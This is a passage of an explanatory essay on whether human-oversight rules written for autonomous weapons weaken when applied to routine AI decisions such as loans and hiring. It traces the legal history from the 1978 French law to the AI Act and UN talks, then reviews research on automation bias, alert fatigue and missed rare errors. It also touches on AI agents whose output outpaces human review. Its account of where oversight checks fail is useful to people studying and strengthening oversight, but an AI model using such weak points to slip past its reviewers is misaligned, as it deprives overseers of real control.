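# Do oversight rules written for extreme cases degrade when applied to routine AI decisions?

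## What are rules for extreme cases, and what would it mean for them to degrade?

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people can check, correct or stop an automated system. Governments demand strict oversight where a machine's mistake could kill someone, as with weapons. Lawmakers now demand something similar for software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment. The worry is that a safeguard suited to a few grave decisions may stop working, or stop being worth the effort, when people have to apply it hundreds of times a week to ordinary ones.

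One such decision is an army officer's choice to approve or refuse a single strike that targeting software has recommended. Another is a bank clerk's decision on the 400th loan recommendation of the week. A clerk who works forty hours and does nothing else has an average of six minutes for each applicant.

The rules for these two people are similar. For an American officer, the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the state of the system, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to the clerk's work if the bank's software falls in the Act's high-risk category. The European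 Commission's *Article 14* requires the software's provider to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and halt the system with a stop button or similar means. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

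Regulators' vocabulary has also converged. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarizes the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance on individual decisions by algorithm, which tells human assessors to weigh all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The term "meaningful human intervention" closely resembles "meaningful human control", the standard proposed for autonomous weapons, which requires that people have enough information, time and authority for their control to be real.

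The resemblance has limits, and the American directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It relies heavily on senior officials, who must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It waives that review for some defensive weapons that intercept very fast or very numerous attacks under a person's supervision. Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law may lift that requirement for police and border work.

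Strict rules all require a responsible person with enough information, enough time and the authority to refuse. The AI Act leaves out time. Articles 14 and 26 set no standard for how long a review should take, unless one reads "support" in Article 26 broadly enough to include it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, tries to fill this gap with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and the power to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal. But it is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not bind banks.

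### Kinds of check, and how they go wrong

Per-decision approval requires a person, such as a clerk, to approve each output before it takes effect. Most people call this a "human in the loop". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong, as the crew of an automatically firing missile-defense battery does.

The phrase "in the loop" is used in different ways and can overstate a person's influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts arrangements by what the person can change. A route planner, for example, may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. It may also offer several routes to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. A clerk who can only confirm or cancel a recommendation is in the weakest of these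 positions, trivial monitoring, and has much less say than one who can alter the amount or reverse the outcome.

Oversight can fail even when the person has real power. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without testing it against other evidence. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI suggestion. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experience did not protect them. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers deals poorly with two causes of the bias, design and the context in which people work.

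Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings or approval requests as these become more numerous or more often pointless. It can look the same as automation bias to an observer, since in both cases the clerk clicks "approve". But a clerk with automation bias has read the recommendation and trusts it, while a clerk with alert fatigue has more or less stopped reading.

Checkbox oversight is a review recorded as done although nobody examined the case. Compliance theater is the same thing across an organization, which keeps up visible procedures that satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives an example from firms preparing for the AI Act. When asked how they have assigned human oversight, teams point to an organizational chart and assume that this is enough.

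### What a human check is for

Whether a check has failed depends on what people wanted from it, and rule-makers seldom spell that out. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) attribute this to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Paul Fitts drew up the original list in 1951 for air traffic control, rating machines better at repetitive work and people better at improvising. Policymakers who accept the list tend to conclude that a person plus a machine will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues argue that the pair is a new system with its own faults. The person may slow the machine down or introduce bias, and the machine may move too fast for the person to judge anything.

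One of their cases is the American destroyer *John McCain*, whose captain chose in 2017 to run a new, error-prone navigation system in manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen pass steering control between stations without noticing. The on-screen notice was in type so small that neither helmsman realized the wrong station was steering. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The step toward more human control had made the ship less safe, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide.

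Crootof and colleagues think people can be useful in such systems. They acknowledge that human-computer teams for a time played better chess than either humans or computers alone, and they take no side on whether people or machines should decide. They draw on legal analysis, accident histories and the engineering literature, which show that these failures happen but not how often.

Their remedy begins with specifying the role of the person in the loop. They list nine possible roles, three of which matter most for strikes and loans.

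The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used software called MIDAS that, without human involvement, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began to garnish wages and tax refunds when no answer came. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer took part. The gap is large, but nobody assigned the cases at random, and the reviewed ones may have been sounder to begin with. Reviewers also let through many false accusations. Human review can also make subtler corrections. A tool's risk estimate for a treatment may be based on blood transfusions being available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust for that.

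Another role is to give people someone to hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues think this is fair only if the person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise the person becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a liability sponge, there to absorb blame. Elish's related term, the moral crumple zone, describes an operator whose blame protects the system and the people who designed or bought it. American road-safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. The drivers were formally in charge but had too little time to do much.

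The remaining purpose is to treat the affected person with respect. On the strong view, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, because a machine reduces the applicant to data. On the weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the human matters because she can hear the applicant's circumstances, give reasons, or reopen the case.

In practice, a reviewer can fail at one of these purposes and still serve another. A clerk who no longer spots the software's mistakes may still explain a refusal and take an appeal seriously, and an applicant could reasonably value that. On the weaker view, though, this has value only while the clerk can change the result. Responsibility is easier to lose, since a clerk with no time to find an error cannot fairly share the blame for it. In some of the other roles, a usual complaint about human review becomes a benefit. For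 example, a rule that a person must approve each trade would curb high-speed trading because people are slow. Crootof and colleagues also describe a "stand-in" role, in which the person is there to prove that somebody did something about automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop are now in that position, but they offer no count.

### Three kinds of degradation

To degrade is to get worse, so the claim needs a comparison with the same kind of check, either at lower volume or at an earlier date. A check that never had any power has failed, but it has not degraded. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize students' grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's External Advisory Group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so the number of cases did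 not cause its failure.

The first kind of degradation is loss of function, in which reviewers still go through the steps of the check but catch few errors. The clerk opens each file, clicks "approve", and so confirms a refusal that the software based on a stranger's debts.

The override rate, here the share of recommendations that the clerk rejects, is a poor measure of this without the base rate, the share of cases in which something is actually wrong. Suppose the software errs in 2 percent of cases, or eight of the clerk's 400. A clerk who rejects eight recommendations may have caught every error, or may have overturned eight good decisions and missed all the bad ones. The same problem affects a case that the EDPS treats as classic automation bias. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendation.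 They would also have done so if the tool had usually been right, so the case is decent evidence that the software influenced officers but weak evidence that they missed its mistakes.

Planted errors are much better evidence because the tester knows the right answer. The EDPS checklist recommends regularly testing operators with "red team" anomalies, which are deliberate faults, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also suggests tracking error-detection rates and auditing a sample of past decisions. If reviewers catch most planted errors at 40 cases a week but few at 400, the check has stopped working, probably because of the volume.

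Excess cost is a different complaint. Here the check works but costs more than the harm it prevents. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, *H* for the harm that each catch prevents and *c* for the cost of one review. Leaving side effects out, the check pays for itself when

*b* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose the clerk's time costs €40 an hour, so a six-minute review costs €4, and the clerk catches half of the 2 percent of decisions that are wrong. The review then breaks even when the average error does €400 of harm. A wrongly refused mortgage probably does more harm than that, but a wrongly refused store card may not. For the officer, *H* is measured in lives, so almost any *c* is justified.

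Volume does not appear in this inequality because ten times as many loans bring ten times the cost and ten times the benefit. Routine decisions fail the test because less is at stake in each one or because errors are rarer. Their frequency matters only if it lowers *d*, in which case loss of function leads to excess cost. If a tired clerk catches a tenth of the errors instead of half, the break-even harm rises from €400 to €2,000. A fuller account would also count the delay to applicants and the good decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Showing excess cost therefore requires the price of review, the catch rate and an estimate of the harm. The harm is the hardest to estimate, since respect and responsibility have no obvious price. The EDPS accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter oversight, and laws that sort AI uses into risk tiers rest on much the same idea.

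Spillover is the kind of degradation in which weak practice in routine decisions lowers the standard in extreme ones. The officer might spend two years clicking through software recommendations for supply shipments, hundreds a week and nearly all of them fine, and then bring the same habit to the strike. Spillover could also happen through definitions, if a signature box that counts as human judgment in payroll software comes to count as human judgment in a weapon.

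This is the most alarming of the three and the hardest to establish, because poor review in banks and armies at the same time could have separate causes. Strike approvals might worsen, for example, because software proposes more targets than anyone can examine. A researcher would have to follow the people, procedures or wording from one setting into the other. One test would be to give the same simulated strike decisions, including a planted error, to officers with and without a background in routine approvals and compare how often each group catches the error.

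## Did oversight rules for loans and hiring come from rules for weapons?

Oversight rules for loans and hiring mostly did not come from rules for weapons. France restricted automated decisions about people in 1978, thirty-four years before the United States issued its first directive on autonomous weapons. The rules that now cover a bank clerk's loan decisions come mainly from that French law and from European safety rules for machinery. The weapons debate influenced them late, mainly through ethics advisers, and affected their vocabulary more than the duties they impose.

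The origin of these rules matters because it affects how we should interpret a failure. If legislators had taken a check designed for rare strikes and applied it to mass lending, its failure would be unsurprising because it wasn't designed for that use. That wouldn't explain the failure of a check written for mass decisions from the start.

### How "meaningful human control" began

The first version of the American directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," and the 2023 version kept it unchanged. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that American diplomats had long based their position at the United Nations on that phrase. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, mines and all systems that are not weapons, so it would not govern hiring software even inside the Pentagon.

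The rival phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. A minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The campaigners wanted a promise that ruled this out. They argued that "human control" by itself excludes very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a machine's mission.

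They therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and spelled out what this requires. The operator and the planners must have information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the mission's aims and the attack's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The paper also comes close to limiting the number of attacks. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful once a system undertakes multiple attacks that each need timely consideration.

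Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit the advocacy group Article 36 with the first use of "meaningful human control" and describe it as a major theme of the UN talks of May 2014. They warn that without a definition it might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They think a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though the pilot may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. Any usable definition, in their view, has to fit such cases. Their own definition requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training.

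*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were leaving "over individual attacks" out of the phrase "meaningful human control". Without those words, it was unclear whether they wanted control of a weapon, of its critical functions or of each attack.

The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify what is being controlled, so it can be applied to things other than weapons, and some of its own promoters helped to broaden it. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts with human control over technology in general. This control improves when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, when users have accurate information and can act in time, and when somebody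 is accountable. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology. The briefing then applies these elements to war.

Writers on weapons also described checkbox oversight, though not by that name. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Roff and Moyes made the same point about someone pressing a "fire" button without understanding the situation.

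### What governments did with it

UN negotiators used a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in the *Rolling Text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed the draft report that followed as a reflection of growing agreement among states.

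The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the next week, records the chair's summary. The report includes a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict.

The Washington Post, relying on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, reported that the United States and Russia had by then forced out a stronger clause. It would have required people to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the story. Tan's summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the diplomats deleted the demand that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, the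 first two qualities on Roff and Moyes's list. Austria's delegate publicly supported part of the account, complaining that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The remaining text was open to very loose readings. Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said for the record that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

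Those negotiations did not start. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the wording grew weaker through the last night of the November conference, until "negotiate" became "elaborate". States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is unsettled. The American directive may change too. Tan reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, and that the government had published no new version by late September.

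Lenders could not have inherited a strict international oversight rule for weapons, because no such rule exists yet. The general law of war binds anyone who plans an attack, but no treaty specifically requires a person to review a target that software has picked. The EU, however, has enacted a binding duty of human oversight for software that scores loan applicants.

### The older rule about files and profiles

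French legislators were responding to a different fear, that the government would link citizens' files across agencies. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, known as SAFARI, to do this through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978.

Article 2 of that law covered decisions that involved assessing human behavior. It barred courts from basing such decisions on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Government offices and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law therefore covered ordinary administrative and commercial decisions from the beginning, under a lighter rule than the one for courts.

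The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea across the Union. Article 15 required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing to evaluate personal aspects. The article's examples of these aspects include creditworthiness, which directly concerns lending, and performance at work, which is closely related to hiring.

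The drafters also foresaw automation bias. In 1992, two decades before the first American directive on autonomous weapons, the European Commission warned in its explanation of an amended draft that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the structure. It gives people a right to be spared decisions "based solely on automated processing", which can include profiling, if these have legal or similarly serious consequences for them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain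 human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of decisions the right covers, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The campaign group Article 36 wanted to place duties on whoever launches an attack, before it happens, whereas the GDPR gives a right to the person affected by a decision, who often has to use it afterwards. The GDPR also doesn't require a human to approve each decision. A bank that relies on the contract exception may refuse loans automatically, provided that a human is available to reconsider, and that human sees only the cases that applicants bring.

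Volume becomes a problem because Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. A bank can try to avoid the article by placing a clerk between the software and the applicant, but the clerk then sees every case, and the bank's legal position depends on her actually reviewing them. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this. Under their guidelines on automated decisions, finalized in 2018, oversight should be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since made Article 22 harder to avoid by treating some credit scores as decisions in themselves.

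It looks unlikely that the authorities took "meaningful" from Article 36, though the campaigners had used the word some four years earlier and their influence can't be ruled out. The word was already in the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the authorities needed some term for the opposite of a token review. The question they were answering, how much human involvement stops a decision from being solely automated, goes back to the French text of 1978. The Dutch regulator's advice on "meaningful human intervention" belongs to the same line of rules, so its similarity to the weapons phrase is weak evidence that it came from there.

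### The stop button came from the factory

The AI Act is modeled on European product safety law. In 1985 European governments adopted the New Approach to regulating goods, in which the law states the essential safety requirements, technical standards fill in the detail, and the manufacturer demonstrates that a product complies before putting the CE mark on it. Legislators later used this method for machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act puts high-risk software through a similar procedure, and its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. It excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes, so it and the Pentagon's directive cover different systems.

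Parts of Article 14 resemble safety rules for machinery. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machines to have an emergency stop and requires designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 14 uses the same phrase and also mentions a stop button. Under the directive, designers must first remove dangers, then guard against those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. Article 14 similarly directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist after the Act's other requirements have been applied. In this tradition, an alert human is the last safeguard, a smaller role than the one Article 36 had in mind.

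A press operator can see a hand under the plate and save it by stopping the machine. A loan officer can't tell from a refusal alone that it is wrong. Stopping the system would halt good and bad decisions alike, and would not show which past ones were mistaken. The factory origin probably also explains why Article 14 sets no standard for review time, since it mainly covers what the maker must build into the product.

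So legislators did extend a rule for dangerous equipment, in this case presses and lifts, to paperwork. But the rule already covered everyday use, since factories run presses all day.

### Where the lines touch

There is one well-documented case of an oversight principle moving from weapons to civilian AI. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on AI and robotics that included a principle of meaningful human control. The group acknowledged that the principle had started as a constraint on future weapons, then applied it to AI in general, saying that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control and so be morally responsible.

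The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven was a member of the group. In the same year, he and Filippo Santoni de Sio published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which extends the concept to self-driving cars and other machines and sets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires that any outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

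Neither condition requires human approval. A car that brakes for a child with nobody touching the pedals could satisfy both, if its makers understood its limits and accepted responsibility. By the time the concept reached civilian machines in this form, it no longer included Article 36's demand for a positive human action each time, but it kept the concern about responsibility.

The Commission's expert group on AI drew on the ethics group's principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The guidelines use "human in the loop" for a person who can intervene in every decision cycle, and "human on the loop" for one who can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. Their third term, "human in command", is for people who oversee the system's overall activity, including its social effects, and decide whether and when to use it.

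Of these terms, "on the loop" is the most likely to have come from the military. US Air Force planners used it in 2009 for people who would monitor drones' decisions, and Human Rights Watch used it in a classification of weapons in 2012. The expert group changed its meaning by adding intervention during design. "In the loop" is a general engineering term. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten levels of automation, written in 1978 for undersea robots, already include a machine that acts if the human approves and one that gives the human a limited time to veto. "In command" comes from a civilian source. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other associations, called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI in a 2017 opinion, whose lead author, Catelijne Muller, later sat on the expert group.

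The expert group also rejected human intervention in every decision cycle, the rule that supposedly spread from weapons to loans and hiring, writing that it "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". The preamble of the AI Act refers to the group's principles, so Article 36 can be linked to the Act through the two advisory groups, but the link is weak. Ideas about responsibility carried over, but the original conditions for approving an attack did not.

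Civilian AI policies have also been used to support concerns about weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022), a report for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, collected civilian AI policies from forty states along with international guidelines, including those of the EU's expert group. It argues that governments that recognize the risks of automated decisions at home should take this as "validation" for parallel concerns about weapons. The report also quotes ten states that object to weapons which "boil life-and-death determinations down to data points". French legislators had much the same objection to judging people by computer profile in 1978. The two debates also share wording. A 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the report cites, covers AI and robotics broadly and expresses concern about systems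 "not under meaningful human control".

Because of this mixing, a weak civilian definition of "control" could end up in a military text. The accounts of the UN talks contain no example of this. Diplomats removed the review of targets directly in September 2026, without relying on banking practice. According to Tan, each side had about ten lawyers.

Some of the language in these rules, and the ethical advice behind the AI Act, did come from rules for weapons, but the duties themselves did not. Data protection law covered credit and work from early on, and its drafters knew by 1992 that people defer to computers. If a human check fails under a bank's caseload, the failure therefore can't be blamed on a misapplied military rule. The weapons proposal warns that control stops being meaningful when a system takes on more decisions than people can consider in time. That warning is the only part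 of the proposal that might have helped the bank's clerk, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains an equivalent.

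## Why would a check that works for rare decisions fail for frequent ones?

The usual explanation is that reviewers have too many cases and too little time. A check can also fail when the reviewer has enough time. If nearly every case she sees is fine, she comes to expect that the next one will be too. Her attention may drift, or she may notice a problem and decide that objecting isn't worth the trouble. These mechanisms would cause failure under different conditions, and some have little to do with how many decisions an organization makes.

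### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

Suppose a bank adds an alarm to its loan software that flags decisions that look wrong, so that a clerk can examine them. How often the alarm is right depends partly on *b*, the base rate of errors. It also depends on the hit rate *h*, the share of wrong decisions that the alarm flags, and on the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of sound decisions that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are true is

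*b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The part before the slash counts the true alarms, and the part after it adds the false ones. An alarm that catches 90 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones gives these results for 10,000 decisions:

| Base rate | Wrong decisions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
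| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The alarm is equally good in every row, but in the last row the clerk has to open about 57 flagged files for each error she finds.

The share of alarms that are true depends on how rare errors are, not on the number of decisions, so it would still be 1.8 percent if the bank made ten million decisions. A bank that buys more accurate software may therefore find that its alarms are false so often that they become a nuisance. A frequent decision that is usually wrong would not have this problem. Michigan's automated fraud accusations were wrong 93 percent of the time, so reviewers would have found an error in almost every file they opened.

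The same formula applies to per-decision approval, because a request for approval is in effect an alarm that goes off for every case, good or bad. Both *h* and *f* therefore equal 1, and the share of true alarms equals the base rate. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, the clerk gets 49 pointless requests for every useful one.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students respond to alarms while doing another task. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter are true and she answers a random quarter, she makes the right choice 62.5 percent of the time, whereas ignoring them all would be right 75 percent of the time. She also misses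 three-quarters of the real problems.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested whether people behave differently when they can check an alarm. Their 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while a monitor flagged containers that might be faulty. The researchers kept the monitor's quality constant and changed only the number of faulty containers, so that the share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

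In the first experiment, the students had no way to verify an alarm. When 10 percent of alarms were true, they responded to only about 16 percent of them. This was sensible, since the scoring penalized ignoring a true alarm as much as responding to a false one.

In the second experiment, students could look up a container's real condition, which took about eight seconds away from their other paid work. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 percent of alarms were true, the students checked most of them and made the right decision about 98 percent of the time. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. But when the researchers gave another group a third task at the same time, students in the 10 percent condition again ignored most alarms.

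So people don't give up on alarms just because errors are rare, at least when checking is quick and the workload is moderate. But the recorded sessions lasted at most 26 minutes, so they can't show how months of false alarms would affect a clerk. A loan file also takes far longer than 14 seconds to check.

### When there are too few minutes per case

At a larger loan desk, software might make 10,000 decisions a week, 100 of them wrong. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, reviewing every decision takes 2,000 hours, or 50 people working full time. The bank employs five, so they have 72 seconds for each decision. If they catch 10 percent of the errors at that speed, they find 10 of the 100, while the bank's records show that a person reviewed every decision.

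The 10 percent catch rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The same five people could instead spend 12 minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, which would contain about ten errors. If they caught all of them, they would do as well as by rushing through every case. Rushing is therefore better than random sampling if a 72-second review catches more than a tenth of the errors, and worse if it catches much less. Choosing the cases well instead of at random would change the comparison again.

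How fast the catch rate falls as reviewers get less time depends on the task. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found that specialists who screen mammograms take a median of 36 seconds for each woman. Those specialists have years of training, and everything they need is on the screen. But if software refuses a loan because it counted a stranger's debts as the applicant's, nothing in the file may look odd, and the clerk could find the mistake only by contacting the credit bureau or the applicant. Without time for a phone call, she will probably catch almost none of these errors.

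This mechanism depends on the number of cases per reviewer, not on the total. A bank with ten times as many decisions and ten times as many reviewers should do no worse, and an overloaded bank should recover when it hires more reviewers. *Fatigue in radiology* (2019), a review of research on medical imaging, describes hospital evidence consistent with this. In a sample of 2.9 million examinations, radiologists who handled more work or worked longer shifts made more serious misinterpretations. These are correlations, and they don't separate the effect of haste from that of tiredness.

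Hiring more reviewers is less useful when the user is also the overseer. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely by themselves, often ask the user to approve their actions along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, tool requests and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The user is in much the same position as the loan desk, but is the only reviewer.

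### Attention

More time helps only if the reviewer uses it. During the Second World War, radar operators started to miss submarines after about 30 minutes of a shift and aircraft after about 45. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also fell after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and regulators have limited how long airport baggage screeners can watch continuously because of it.

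The best evidence against the idea that people miss more as they check more cases comes from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, who analyzed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, each read by two of 360 experts. They point out that only four of hundreds of studies had looked at real working conditions. Screening found cancer in only 0.82 percent of the women, but the share of cancers the experts caught did not fall over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The experts also got faster, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent.

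This is a reason to be cautious about predicting that a clerk will review her 200th file of the day less carefully than her first. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, though, and the clerk may not be able to do either. An earlier study of 610,104 women in Norway did find a small decline, with experts detecting about 5 percent fewer cancers by the 100th case.

People tend to miss targets that seldom appear, however long they have been working. Because of this low-prevalence effect, a reviewer can be steady all day and still miss a great deal. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when they appeared in half the images and 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent.

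Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Cancers still made up only about 1 percent of what the radiologists saw, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. The clinic and the laboratory differ in other ways, but those differences should have favored the clinic, where the radiologists believed the patients were real.

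Researchers disagree about the cause. People may get worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or they may see as well as before but demand more evidence before they say that something is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence people demand, with no significant change in their ability to tell targets from their surroundings. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The smaller studies reported larger effects, so the published record may exaggerate the size of the effect.

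Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a simpler explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If a clerk demands too much evidence, reminding her that errors do occur might lower the amount she demands, but if she is bored, she may need shorter or more varied work. Both accounts predict that she will miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer.

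The laboratory figures could overstate the problem for loan decisions. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect in experiments that told people after each answer whether they were right, but a loan clerk rarely learns that she approved a wrongful refusal, because the applicant goes away. In some experiments where people sort items into categories without feedback, the effect reverses, and people start counting borderline items as targets. Deciding whether a refusal was justified may be more like sorting than like looking for a T.

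Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce missed errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who sorted cases missed more of the rare ones, and in one version of the task each person missed over half when 10 percent of cases were positive. Pooling more people's judgments in that version raised the miss rate. If three reviewers each miss 60 percent of errors independently and the majority decides, the group misses about 65 percent. Letting any one of them raise an objection would cut that to about 22 percent but produce more false objections.

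A reviewer's expectations may also change from one case to the next. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversee AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which did not appear as obvious failures. Right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Eleven cases are too few to rely on, but the drop suggests that caution can wear off quickly. Participants who had missed a defect were often highly confident.

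### Why agreeing is easier

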